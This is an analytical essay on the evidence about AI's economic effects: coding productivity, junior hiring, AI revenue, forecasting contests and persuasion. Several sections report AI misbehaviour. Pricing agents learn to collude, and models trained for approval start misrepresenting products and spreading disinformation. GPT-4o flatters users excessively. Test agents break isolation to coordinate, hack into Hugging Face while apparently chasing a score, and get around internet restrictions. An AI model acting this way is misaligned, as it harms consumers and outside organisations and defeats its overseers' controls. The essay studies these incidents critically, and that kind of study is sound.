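*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) finds that the gains from AI tools shrink steadily from writing code to releasing software. The study covers more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, and matches each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier.

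| Stage | Output after adopting all types of AI coding tool, compared with before |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases of finished software | 1.3 times |

Demirer and colleagues then looked at four large marketplaces for apps and other software, including Apple's and Google's. More new apps appeared in most of them from mid-2025, but the total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any marketplace. A growing share of new apps had almost no users.

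Their explanation is that each stage combines what arrives from the stage before with human work, and that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. Economists measure how easily one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution. At zero, extra code would be useless without extra human effort to go with it. Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of 0.25. If the two inputs have equal weight (an assumption made here to keep the arithmetic simple), the output of a stage is

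Y = (½X⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

where X is the input from the previous stage, H is human work, and both equal 1 before AI arrives. If AI doubles X and human work stays the same, output rises by 21%. If AI makes X unlimited, output rises by only 26%. When that 26% passes through another stage of the same kind, it shrinks to 10%, and after a third stage it is less than 5%. A company could therefore have coding agents of almost any ability and still release little more software, unless AI also took over the later stages.

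AI has started to review code at He and colleagues' company, and Demirer and colleagues find that newer agents help at later stages than the original autocomplete tools did. The stage that limits output can therefore change, and the estimated 30% gain in releases may become outdated. Quartz (2026) notes that code written today may take months to reach customers, and that autonomous coding agents became widely available only in mid-2025. The study also leaves out software that companies write for their own use, which is a large part of the industry. Customers' attention is a harder limit to remove, because people have only so many hours to spend on apps.

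### Productivity in the wider economy

The gains in software are too narrow to show up in national statistics. Windows on Theory's *Thoughts by a non-economist on AI and economics* puts the software industry at about 2% of the American economy, so automating all of it would add only about 2% to output if nothing else changed. It also notes that American output per person has grown at roughly 2% a year for 150 years, through electrification, the car and the internet. Steady growth so far is therefore poor evidence that AI is unimportant, since some very important technologies did not change the growth rate.

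Firms' own reports are more direct evidence, and most show little effect. In the survey of 6,000 firms, 89% said AI had had no effect on their productivity over the previous three years. *The state of AI in 2026*, by the consulting firm McKinsey, found that 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up their use of AI agents, compared with 27% a year earlier. The share of companies reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%. These results could mean that AI is at an early stage, as electricity once was in factories, or that it is less useful than firms had hoped.

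Such answers also depend on managers noticing the effect. In a trial by METR, experienced programmers believed AI had made them 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower. METR later found signs of a speed-up with newer tools but did not consider the evidence reliable. If skilled people can misjudge the direction of the effect on their own work, an executive's estimate for a whole company may also be too high or too low.

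### Young workers in exposed jobs

If AI were replacing labour on a large scale, employment should have fallen most in jobs whose tasks language models can do. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) tests this with payroll records from ADP, which handles wages for many American employers. The main sample covers 3.5 to 5 million employees a month from January 2021 to June 2026. The paper ranks occupations by exposure to AI and divides them into five groups.

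Overall, they found no widespread job losses. Total employment in the sample grew by about 6% between November 2022 and June 2026, and even the most exposed group grew by about 4%. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. Young people's employment in exposed jobs was therefore 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the other three groups (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). More than half of that gap came from the fall in exposed jobs, and the rest came from growth in the other jobs. Older workers showed no comparable gap.

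Two details are consistent with AI having caused the fall. It was concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to do tasks for them, while employment was flat or rising where they mostly use it as an aid. The fall also came mainly from firms hiring fewer young people, with little increase in departures. Not filling a vacancy is an easy way to save labour because it requires no notice or severance pay. PYMNTS's *New Data Shows Small Businesses Use AI to Grow Without Hiring* similarly found that small firms responding to AI were about four times as likely to skip a hire as to lay somebody off.

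Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim that AI caused the gap. It shrinks when they control for how much education each occupation requires, and some of the difference between exposed and other jobs began before ChatGPT. Their sample overrepresents large firms, includes only firms that survived the whole period, and shows a larger gap than national surveys do.

Lambert and Schindler (2026) offer a rival explanation in *The Broken Ladder*. Working from home makes beginners harder to supervise and slows their learning, so firms with remote staff have more reason to hire experienced people. The jobs people can do at home are largely the ones language models can help with. The correlation between the two rankings of occupations is 0.77, where 1 would be a perfect match, so in a study that measures only exposure to AI, the effect of remote work could easily look like an effect of AI.

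Lambert and Schindler examined 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia from 2017 to 2025. When they considered AI or remote work alone, high exposure to either predicted a fall of around five percentage points in the junior share of new hires. When they considered both together, the effect of remote work remained, but the effect of AI shrank sharply and was often indistinguishable from zero. They also found that firms that advertised remote jobs in 2021–22 later hired fewer beginners than similar firms that did not.

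The timing also supports their argument. Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* reports their finding that junior hiring began to fall in early 2022, several months before ChatGPT came out. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (2026), which draws on more than 10 million LinkedIn profiles, also finds that graduates began taking longer to get jobs in exposed fields before November 2022. Temple University's *New Temple study suggests remote work, not AI, may be hurting young* (2026) describes research by the economist Joshua Mask, who found lower pay for new workers in jobs suited to remote work but no consistent harm in jobs exposed to AI.

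Brynjolfsson and colleagues can reasonably reply that their gap remains when they control for remote work, and that it grew from 15% to 19% between July 2025 and June 2026, long after most offices had settled into their new working arrangements. Lambert and Schindler's data stop in 2025, so they cannot show what caused the most recent part of the increase. On current evidence, remote work probably explains much of the early decline in junior hiring, and AI may explain more of the later part. The two may also have reinforced each other. Forked Lightning suggests that remote work split junior jobs into separate written tasks, which made them easier for firms to automate.

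Household survey data give mixed evidence on whether AI mainly threatens graduates. *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (2025) used the American government's monthly household survey and found that, in occupations exposed to AI, the numbers of workers under 30 and workers without a degree fell while the number of graduates rose. Unemployment among graduates from those occupations still rose by a noticeable but modest 0.55 percentage points, which suggests that more of them were both finding and losing jobs. However, the survey assigns unemployed people to their last occupation, so this figure excludes graduates who never found a first job, and the payroll data show the problem in first jobs.

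Firms have mostly used AI to help their staff rather than replace them. In the Goldman Sachs survey, 84% of the owners who used AI said it had not changed the size of their workforce, 6% had cut jobs and 5% had added them. MHL News' *Half of Small Business Workers Use AI* reports that only 6% of small-business employees who use AI have it run a process with minimal human involvement. Some firms do use AI to replace labour, but this is still a minor use and has mostly affected potential hires.

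### Revenue

AI companies' revenue has grown much faster than adoption or employment has changed. The usual measure is annualised revenue, which is a recent month's sales multiplied by twelve. OpenAI's rose from $6 billion in 2024 to more than $20 billion in 2025, according to its chief financial officer. Axios, citing unnamed sources, reported in September 2026 that it was close to $70 billion. Reuters, citing a single source, had reported in August that Anthropic's had passed $65 billion by the end of July. None of these figures comes from audited accounts, and annualising a good month can overstate the year's revenue.

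Even if the revenue figures are only roughly right, they seem hard to reconcile with the Census Bureau's measure of the share of firms using AI, which rises by half a percentage point a month. The company that He and colleagues studied shows how both can be true. Between July 2025 and April 2026, its monthly spending per developer on Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, rose about twentyfold, from $42 to $856, while pull requests per developer rose about 1.7 times. The Census Bureau would have counted it as one firm using AI at both dates. Revenue can therefore rise sharply because existing customers use AI much more, even when few new firms adopt it.

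The spending may also make sense for the company. An extra $814 a month per developer bought about 18 extra pull requests, or roughly $45 each if AI produced them all, which is less than many programmers earn in an hour. But this excludes the time people spent reviewing the code, and the company cannot profit from extra code that customers never use. If other firms find the same gap between code written and software sold, some of this revenue could disappear as quickly as it grew.

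So far the boring-capitalism view has predicted the pace and channels of AI's effects fairly well, but these data cannot test the risk of a rare catastrophe. The Census Bureau counts an AI laboratory as a single firm, so a laboratory could hand all of its research to AI, the development that most worries the *AI 2027* side, without changing the adoption rate. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 with no noticeable effect on payrolls or app downloads. Researchers average over thousands of firms so that one unusual event will not distort the result, but a catastrophe could begin with such an event.

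## Unplanned effects in experiments and incidents

Researchers can give an AI system a commercial goal in a simulated market and record everything else it does, in detail that business surveys and payroll records miss. The simulations are much simpler than real markets, but they let researchers test directly whether knowing every seller's goal is enough to predict the market's outcome.

### Programs that kept prices high

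In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues made two pricing programs compete as sellers of similar products. In each period both programs set a price, and the cheaper seller attracted more customers. If a unit costs $1 to make, two sellers who competed only once would charge about $1.47, the competitive price, because neither could gain by changing its own price alone. A single owner of both firms would charge about $1.92, the monopoly price. Rivals who compete repeatedly can get close to the monopoly price without discussing it, as long as each expects the other to answer a price cut with a price war.

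The programs used Q-learning, a form of trial and error. Each program kept a table of estimates, called Q, of the profit it would eventually earn from each of 15 possible prices, given the two prices in the previous period. The table had 15 × 15 × 15 = 3,375 entries, and the program updated one of them after every period:

new Q = (1 − α) × old Q + α × (profit this period + δ × best Q in the new situation)

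Here α sets how quickly the program learns and δ sets how much weight it gives future profit. At first the programs chose prices at random, and later they nearly always chose the price with the highest estimate. The programs had no instructions to cooperate and no way to communicate.

Calvano and colleagues waited for the programs to settle and then calculated

Δ = (average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

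which is 0 under full competition and 1 under monopoly. They tried 10,000 combinations of settings, and the average Δ was between 70% and 90% throughout. When one program cut its price, the other cut its own for a while, and then both gradually went back up. When the researchers made the programs short-sighted or removed their memory, so that punishment no longer worked, most of the extra profit disappeared. This is good evidence that the programs had learned to punish price cuts and had not simply failed to learn how to compete.

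The programs learned very slowly, however, needing 850,000 periods on average with mid-range settings. A shop that changed its price every minute would take about 19 months to complete that many periods, and its customers and costs would have to stay the same throughout. The programs began raising prices much earlier, but few firms would put up with so much random pricing in the meantime.

Language models don't need this training. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put two copies of GPT-4 into almost the same market for only 300 periods. Each copy saw recent prices, its own sales and profits, and the notes it had written in the previous period. The researchers instructed each copy in ordinary English to maximise long-run profit. They tried two versions of these instructions, with 21 runs of each. In one, they warned against actions that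 "undermine profitability". In the other, they encouraged risky experiments and mentioned that a seller who charges less than a competitor usually sells more.

Both versions led to prices above the competitive level, but the first led to much higher prices and near-monopoly profits. A merchant could have written either version in good faith. Asking the model would not have revealed the problem, because when Fish and colleagues asked GPT-4 whether it would lead them to collude with other sellers, its answer was no.

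To find out why prices stayed high, Fish and colleagues reset the simulation to an earlier point, replaced one copy's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war, and ran it again. The copy then raised its price by about 5% of the monopoly mark-up. A sentence about undercutting the competitor lowered the price by about the same amount. The notes therefore had a small effect on prices, and only 239 of the more than 88,000 sentences in the original notes mentioned price wars. In an August 2026 version of the paper, they report that their main results also hold for GPT-5.2, a much newer model.

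### What later pricing experiments changed

An independent replication, *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026), reproduced only part of this. It used the same market and instructions with a cheaper model, DeepSeek-V3.1. The wording again clearly affected prices, but they did not end up too high with both versions. Prices were above the competitive level in 76% of runs with the first version and 29% with the second, where the average price was below that level. With the first version, prices exceeded the monopoly price in only about 5% of runs.

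High prices also depend on how similar the sellers are. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* that identical language-model sellers kept prices 22% above the competitive level. The markup fell to 10% when some sellers gave less weight to future profit than others, and to 7% when some had less data. Adding more competitors broke up the collusion. Mixing larger and smaller models did not, because one seller then led and the other followed. Real sellers differ in many such ways, so experiments with two identical copies probably exaggerate the danger of collusion.

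The way a firm connects a language model to the market can determine how high prices are. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) studied two sellers of an identical product, where the cheaper one gets every customer. Older learning programs rarely keep prices high in such a market, and 25 of the 28 pairings tested in the study ended with prices close to cost. Language models that set a new price every period and saw the full record of both sellers' prices could keep prices high. When models saw only a summary of their own profits and revised their pricing plan every 25 periods, their prices moved towards cost. When the researchers mixed different set-ups, one model sometimes held a high price while the other repeatedly undercut it, and both still charged more than cost.

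All these sellers had profit as their goal. Bichler and colleagues point out that economic theory shows which prices repeated competition can sustain, but does not predict which of them a particular learning process will reach. To predict that, an economist would also need to know the wording of the instructions, the records each model receives and the kind of rival it faces. Without these details, she could still make useful pattern predictions in Hayek's sense, such as lower prices when sellers are more numerous and more varied.

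Some evidence from a real market fits the simulations. Stephanie Assad and colleagues (2024) studied German petrol stations after pricing software became widely available in 2017. Where two stations competed, profit margins rose only if both appeared to have adopted the software. This is weaker evidence than an experiment, because the researchers had to infer adoption from sudden changes in how often and how quickly stations altered their prices. The software also predates today's language models.

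Garra then tested three remedies. A warning in the instructions lowered prices, but not to the competitive level. Charging sellers for the damages they could expect to pay if a court caught them overcharging brought prices close to that level. Adding a third, active seller had the largest effect. Changing the incentives worked better than warning the model. This is encouraging for economists, but it comes from one small study that cost about $100 to run.

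### Training for sales, votes and attention

Models that write advertisements or campaign messages have many more ways to succeed than pricing agents, which can only choose a number, and some of those ways are dishonest. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open models, Qwen and Llama, to win over an audience. The models wrote sales pitches for electronic goods, statements for political candidates and social media posts about news stories. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, played 20 different people who read two competing messages and chose one. El and Zou then trained each writing model on the messages the audience had preferred. In a second method, called text feedback, the writing model also learned to predict what the audience would think of each message.

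GPT-4o then checked new messages for harmful content, such as claims that the product description did not support. In one case, a trained model advertised a watch case as silicone when the description didn't mention a material. In another, a model raised the death toll of a bombing from 78 to 80. The models did this even though they had been instructed to be truthful.

The paper's abstract reports a 6.3% increase in sales alongside a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, and a 4.9% gain in votes alongside 22.3% more disinformation. These pairs are misleading because the two sales figures come from different training methods and the two election figures come from different models. The 6.3% "increase in sales" also means only that the audience preferred the trained model's pitch 56.3% of the time. The table gives matching results for text feedback.

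| Message and harm | Model | Audience preferred the trained model | Harmful messages before training | Harmful messages after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, misrepresentation | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Sales, misrepresentation | Llama | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Elections, disinformation | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.70% | 7.23% |
| Elections, disinformation | Llama | 54.9% | 5.08% | 6.41% |
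| Social media, disinformation | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.66% | 4.79% |
| Social media, disinformation | Llama | 52.4% | 7.78% | 5.53% |

Some of these changes are tiny. If Qwen wrote one pitch for each of the 1,024 test products, about 9 would have misrepresented the product before training and about 13 afterwards. El and Zou could report this as a 40% rise, even though Qwen hardly became more persuasive. The rise in Qwen's social media disinformation is much larger, from about 17 posts to 49.

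El and Zou also measured populist rhetoric and encouragement of unsafe behaviour. Harm increased in nine of the ten combinations of model and type of harm. The exception was Llama's social media disinformation, which fell by more than a quarter with text feedback, even though the audience liked its posts better. Someone who knew only that the models were competing for approval could have guessed that most would become less honest, as salespeople sometimes do, but would have been wrong about Llama's disinformation.

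Only one of these results was tested with real people. In 925 comparisons, they preferred the trained Llama's sales pitches 56.2% of the time, almost the same rate as the simulated audience's. This shows that the training worked on human buyers, who couldn't check the claims. It doesn't show how voters would react to the political messages, or whether a company that misled its customers would keep them. The simulated audience never received the product, so it couldn't return it or leave a bad review as a shop's customers can.

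### Flattery in ChatGPT

OpenAI ran into a similar problem with ChatGPT, which hundreds of millions of people were using. On 25 April 2025 it released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model. The updated model flattered users excessively, praised poor ideas, encouraged anger and endorsed impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that it had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the model's training signals, which weakened another signal that had limited flattery. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery. It released the new version after the usual tests looked good and most people in a small trial liked it.

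An economist might have predicted that training a product on customers' approval would make it behave in ways that win their approval, but the effects on those customers were much harder to foresee. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* lists "AI psychosis", an informal name for delusions that chatbots seem to encourage, among the effects that surprised most observers.

*Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (OpenAI, October 2025) later estimated how many users were in distress. In a given week, about 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, about 0.15% had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and about 0.15% seemed unusually attached to ChatGPT. With 800 million weekly users, that is about 560,000 people in the first group and 1.2 million in each of the other two, though the groups may overlap.

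These figures describe ChatGPT's users but don't measure its effect on them. About one American adult in twenty has serious thoughts of suicide in a given year, so any product with 800 million users will have many who are suicidal. Some may turn to a chatbot because they are already in distress, and it may help some of them. To estimate the harm, researchers would need to know how the same people would have fared without the chatbot.

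In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI over his conversations with ChatGPT. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused his death. Chat records can show what Raine read, and a court may decide whether OpenAI was negligent, but one case cannot show how often chatbots worsen the mental health of vulnerable people.

Experiments have established some smaller effects. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Myra Cheng and colleagues found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. They then ran experiments with 1,604 people, some of whom discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. Those who got flattering answers became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated the answers more highly and were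 more willing to use the chatbot again. Because Cheng and colleagues randomly assigned people to flattering or non-flattering answers, the flattery probably caused these differences. But the effect was a change in attitudes after a short exchange, which is much less severe than a psychotic episode.

Longer use is harder to study. In 2025 researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and OpenAI followed 981 people who used ChatGPT for four weeks. The heaviest users were lonelier and more dependent on it by the end. The researchers randomly assigned people to text or voice and to different topics, but participants chose how long to chat. Lonely people may chat more, so the result doesn't show that heavy use caused the loneliness or dependence.

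The market's response to flattery was mixed. Embarrassing publicity gave OpenAI a reason to withdraw the April update quickly, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect. Yet when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o that August, so many users complained that the company restored it for paying customers within days. Customers who punish a product that annoys them may still pay for a harmful one if they enjoy using it.

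### Agents that caused harm during tests

Narayanan and Kapoor summarise their thesis in the guide with the sentence "Benefits and risks are realized when AI is deployed, not when it is developed." Flattery fits the thesis well, since it could hurt people only once they were using the model. If the thesis is true, governments can worry less about how fast laboratories improve their models and concentrate on how people use them.

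In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of a large group of AI agents when the agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, which investigated, reported that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another but had exchanged tens of thousands of messages. METR thought they were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored. OpenAI had not sold these agents, and no customer had asked for the attack.

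In the same month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three outside organisations during tests it had set up incorrectly. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, recorded 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 10 of 122 test runs.

The sentence in the guide is therefore false if taken literally. Narayanan and Kapoor were more cautious in their original essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, where they wrote that benefits and risks arise "primarily" from deployment. That claim still holds, because a few break-ins during tests are minor compared with everything that can go wrong when hundreds of millions of people use a product.

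They could also argue that an agent with tools and a connection to the outside world is already deployed, even if nobody has paid for it. This is a sensible meaning of "deployed", but it changes the policy advice. The essay approves of regulators who focus more on the use of AI than on its development, with exceptions such as transparency rules. If a laboratory's private tests count as use, regulators need to look inside the laboratory before there is any product.

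The break-in is a more serious problem for Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that a badly behaved system will fail at small tasks before anyone trusts it with large ones. A trial stage protects the public only if the trial is safe, and although the OpenAI agents did fail early, another company suffered the consequences.

The essay also discusses an AI agent trained to race a boat in a video game. It learned to circle and hit the same targets for points instead of finishing the race. Narayanan and Kapoor expected agents that chase a single score to be more ineffective than dangerous in the real world. The agents at Hugging Face were effective enough to break into a company, and if METR is right about their motive, they were also chasing a score. As in the Flash Crash, testing a single agent might not have revealed what the group would do.

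Narayanan and Kapoor can still reasonably reply that the damage was limited and institutions responded much as they do to other dangerous technologies. Hugging Face disclosed the attack within days. OpenAI contained the agents and paused some of its training. In August, OpenAI published a technical report and METR published its own findings. Older technologies have also hurt people during tests, so harm during development can be an ordinary feature of a normal technology. In March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Arizona. Uber suspended its tests and sold the self-driving unit in 2020. Narayanan and Kapoor partly attribute the unit's failure to its poor safety record.

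The attack ended on 13 July and Hugging Face made it public on 16 July, but OpenAI did not conclude until 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out. Live monitoring is one of the controls that Narayanan and Kapoor rely on, and a leading AI company did not have enough of it even while deliberately testing for dangerous abilities. When an agent got around OpenAI's internet restrictions in September, the company caught it and stopped the training run, so its monitoring may have improved more than its barriers.

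### What the incidents leave open

These reports don't establish rates. In one, 700 of 1,200 agents joined an attack, but the agents were in contact with one another, so this was one event involving many agents rather than 1,200 separate trials. It therefore doesn't show that an agent has a 58% chance of joining an attack. In the next test, all of them might join, or none.

AISI's figures are more useful because they include the runs in which nothing went wrong. Ten runs out of 122 is about 8%, and if the runs were independent, the true rate for that kind of test could plausibly be between 4% and 15%. But it would be a mistake to apply this rate to an office agent that books flights. Testers choose difficult tasks and sometimes switch off safeguards to find out what a model can do, while an office agent may run thousands of times a day with much wider access to real accounts.

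The incidents also do not show how AI could cause a catastrophe. To take control permanently, agents would have to keep their access after people tried to remove them, obtain computing power and money, and withstand a coordinated response from companies and governments. The agents at Hugging Face got through a company's defences, which had looked like a difficult early step, but OpenAI could still shut them down. Yudkowsky and Soares would answer that OpenAI could do so only because the agents were far weaker than the systems they fear. That may be true, but then the break-in is weak evidence of how a contest with such a system would go.

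The compulsory accident reports that Narayanan and Kapoor want would help investigators find common causes. But to learn whether agents are becoming safer, regulators would also need to know how many tests the laboratories ran without an accident. Ten break-ins in a year would be alarming if the laboratories had run a hundred tests, but much less so if they had run a million.

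## How the forecasts have fared

Forecasts need to be counted in the same way as accidents. A correct prediction is impressive only if its author did not also make a dozen wrong ones, and readers can check this only when the author gave dates and used precise wording. Both sides of the AI debate have published some such predictions, and enough time has passed to judge a few.

### Forecasting contests

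In their April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor made two predictions about what AI would fail to do. First, they wrote that "AI will not be able to meaningfully outperform trained humans" at predicting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the humans work in teams and have simple automated tools. They argued that good forecasters are already close to the limit of how accurately such events can be predicted.

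The forecasting site Metaculus tested something close to this in early 2026. It asked 173 AI systems, or bots, 297 questions. Typical questions were how many cars Tesla would deliver in the first quarter and whether OpenAI would file to sell shares by mid-March. Ten professional forecasters answered 99 of the same questions, and Metaculus hid their answers from the bots. It then combined the professionals' forecasts into one team forecast, did the same for ten of the best bots, and scored each team on the probability it had given to what happened.

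A score of zero would mean the teams were equally accurate. The bot team scored −1.25, with a 95% confidence interval from −4.87 to 2.37, so the professionals' narrow win could easily have been luck. In the second quarter of 2025, the bots had scored −20.03. If every question had been yes-or-no, a score of −20 would mean that the professionals typically gave the actual outcome a probability about 22% higher than the bots did, and a score of −1.25 would mean about 1% higher.

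The bots improved abruptly. In the three comparisons before that, Metaculus had recorded scores of −11.3, −8.9 and −17.7, with no sign that the bots were catching up. Anyone extrapolating from the first four results would have expected another clear win for the professionals. Nine of the ten professionals still individually beat every bot in 2026.

Metaculus also runs a seasonal Cup, in which people and bots compete on about fifty questions. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that in three Cups between summer 2025 and spring 2026, Metaculus's own bots placed no higher than 37th, 23rd and 33rd. Outside developers' bots did better. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes a Cup in which people took the first two places and an AI from the company Preseen came third. An AI has since won a seasonal Cup for the first time. With so few questions and so many entrants, winning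 any one Cup takes a lot of luck, so the professionals' near-draw with the bots is better evidence than the win.

Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction has survived as written. A draw does not count as meaningfully outperforming anyone, the prediction was about teams of people, and many of the questions were about business or sport. But they were predicting a limit on forecasting accuracy, and there is no sign of one so far. If people are near that limit, the bots should level off at about the professionals' accuracy. If the bots clearly outperform the professionals over the next few tournaments, both the prediction and Narayanan and Kapoor's explanation for it will have failed.

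The AI Futures Project also cites past improvements in forecasting as a reason to doubt that people are near the limit. Someone looking for the best forecasters in 1980 would have chosen professional pundits. The psychologist Philip Tetlock later identified "superforecasters", people with unusually accurate records, who outperformed the previous best. Metaculus then found ways to weight a crowd's forecasts that beat individual forecasters. The AI Futures Project concedes that forecasting is a well-chosen example and that little room for improvement may remain.

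### Persuasion

Narayanan and Kapoor made the same prediction about "persuading people to act against their own self-interest". They stressed self-interest because researchers usually ask people to do something that requires little sacrifice. They cited an earlier study that tested whether AI could persuade people to give a £20 bonus to charity, something they noted people often do anyway.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger set of experiments, with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three experiments, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them former world champions. The debaters chose the issues, were paid for about eight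 hours of preparation and could win up to £1,000. The table shows how much each group changed people's opinions, compared with a chat about a neutral subject.

| Human persuaders | Their effect (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
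| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

For the coaching, 43 of the debaters spent two four-hour sessions practising against the AI that had beaten them. They could see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. They improved slightly, but by too little to rule out chance.

The AI's advantage seems to have come from speed. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write short replies at human speed, it did no better than the coached debaters, and its checkable claims fell from 37 per conversation to about 12. Across all the groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion very well, and false claims persuaded people about as well as true ones.

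None of this contradicts Narayanan and Kapoor's wording, because changing your mind about a policy doesn't require giving anything up. The fourth experiment comes closer, since people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. Compared with a neutral chat, the AI raised the average gift by 21 pence and the canvassers raised it by 7. The AI was much more persuasive, but giving up 21 pence for a good cause is hardly acting against your own interest in the sense Narayanan and Kapoor meant.

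The results weaken the reasoning behind the prediction more than the prediction itself. Narayanan and Kapoor thought that people were near the limit of possible performance in persuasion too, and that superhuman speed matters in only a few tasks, such as chess. Persuasion by text now looks like one of those tasks. It is hard to test directly whether AI's advantage extends to harmful requests, because ethics committees would not let researchers try to persuade people to give up their savings. Fraud records might help, but victims often don't know whether a person or an AI wrote to them.

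The effects also faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. After four and a half months, neither the AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on donations.

### Better on technology than on society

Narayanan and Kapoor said in 2025 that AI manipulation of elections had not happened, and the newer evidence is mixed. Hackenburg and colleagues cite reports that political campaigns and covert influence operations already use AI to hold text conversations with voters. Their own results show that such conversations can change opinions, at least for a while. But they did not measure votes, and they paid people to take part in conversations that typically lasted 14 minutes.

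A campaign would have trouble getting that much attention. Suppose it persuades one voter in fifty to talk to its chatbot, and one in ten of those voters switches sides. The campaign gains 0.2% of the vote and its opponent loses the same amount, which would decide only a very close election. A forecaster could therefore have correctly predicted how persuasive AI would be and still been wrong about its political effects.

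In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the *AI 2027* team, wrote *What 2026 looks like*, an essay forecasting the coming years one by one. He expected bigger models that could handle images as well as text, training runs that cost hundreds of millions of dollars, and enormous excitement about chatbots. The broad picture was unusually accurate for the time, but some advances came sooner than he expected. He predicted that AI would match expert players of Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation and betrayal, in 2025, but Meta's program Cicero ranked in the top tenth of players in an online league in 2022.

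He also expected AI-driven propaganda and censorship to help split the internet into separate ideological territories. This has not happened to nearly the extent he described, and he has conceded that his forecasts were much worse on social effects than on technology.

Popper's argument would lead one to expect the opposite result, since he thought nobody could predict future discoveries. Kokotajlo did well because progress after 2021 came largely from scaling up known methods, so he could extrapolate without guessing at an invention. He had no comparable trend for how voters, governments and social media companies would respond to one another.

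Predictions about jobs have gone wrong in a similar way. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, one of the inventors of modern AI, said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would read scans better than they could within five years, or perhaps ten. The economist Noah Smith points out on his blog, Noahpinion, that radiologists' hiring and pay boomed instead. In 2025 Hinton said that he had spoken too broadly, that he had been thinking only of image analysis, and that he was wrong about the timing but not the direction. His defence is reasonable as a claim about the technology, but it would have been little help to a medical student who had followed his advice.

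### The pace of progress

*AI 2027* describes a scenario in which AI matches the best programmers in March 2027, 23 months after publication. By the project's own estimate, AI progressed in 2025 at about 65% of the scenario's pace, a figure it later revised to "more like 75%". At 65%, reaching that milestone would take about 35 months, until March 2028, and at 75% about 31 months, until November 2027.

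A delay of eight to twelve months is small compared with the gap between *AI 2027* and forecasts of slow change over decades. But the authors chose what to measure and how to weigh it, and an independent grader might have given a higher or lower score. The grade also covers the least distinctive part of the scenario, since almost none of its steep acceleration happens in 2025. Progress at close to the predicted pace in that year doesn't show that the later acceleration will happen.

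Experts as a group have usually underestimated how well AI would do on tests. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked superforecasters and specialists how likely AI was to reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. On average, the superforecasters said 2.3% and the AI specialists 8.6%. Models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that standard in July 2025. The institute has since found that the median expert in a newer panel also underestimated progress on benchmarks, the standard tests of AI ability.

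This record is a good reason to expect AI to pass tests sooner than most experts predict. It is a weaker reason to move up forecasts of mass unemployment or catastrophe, because the Olympiad, like most of the tasks in which AI has surprised people, has clear answers. The institute also found no clear link between people's accuracy on short-term questions and how likely they thought a long-term catastrophe was, so neither the worried nor the relaxed have earned more trust.

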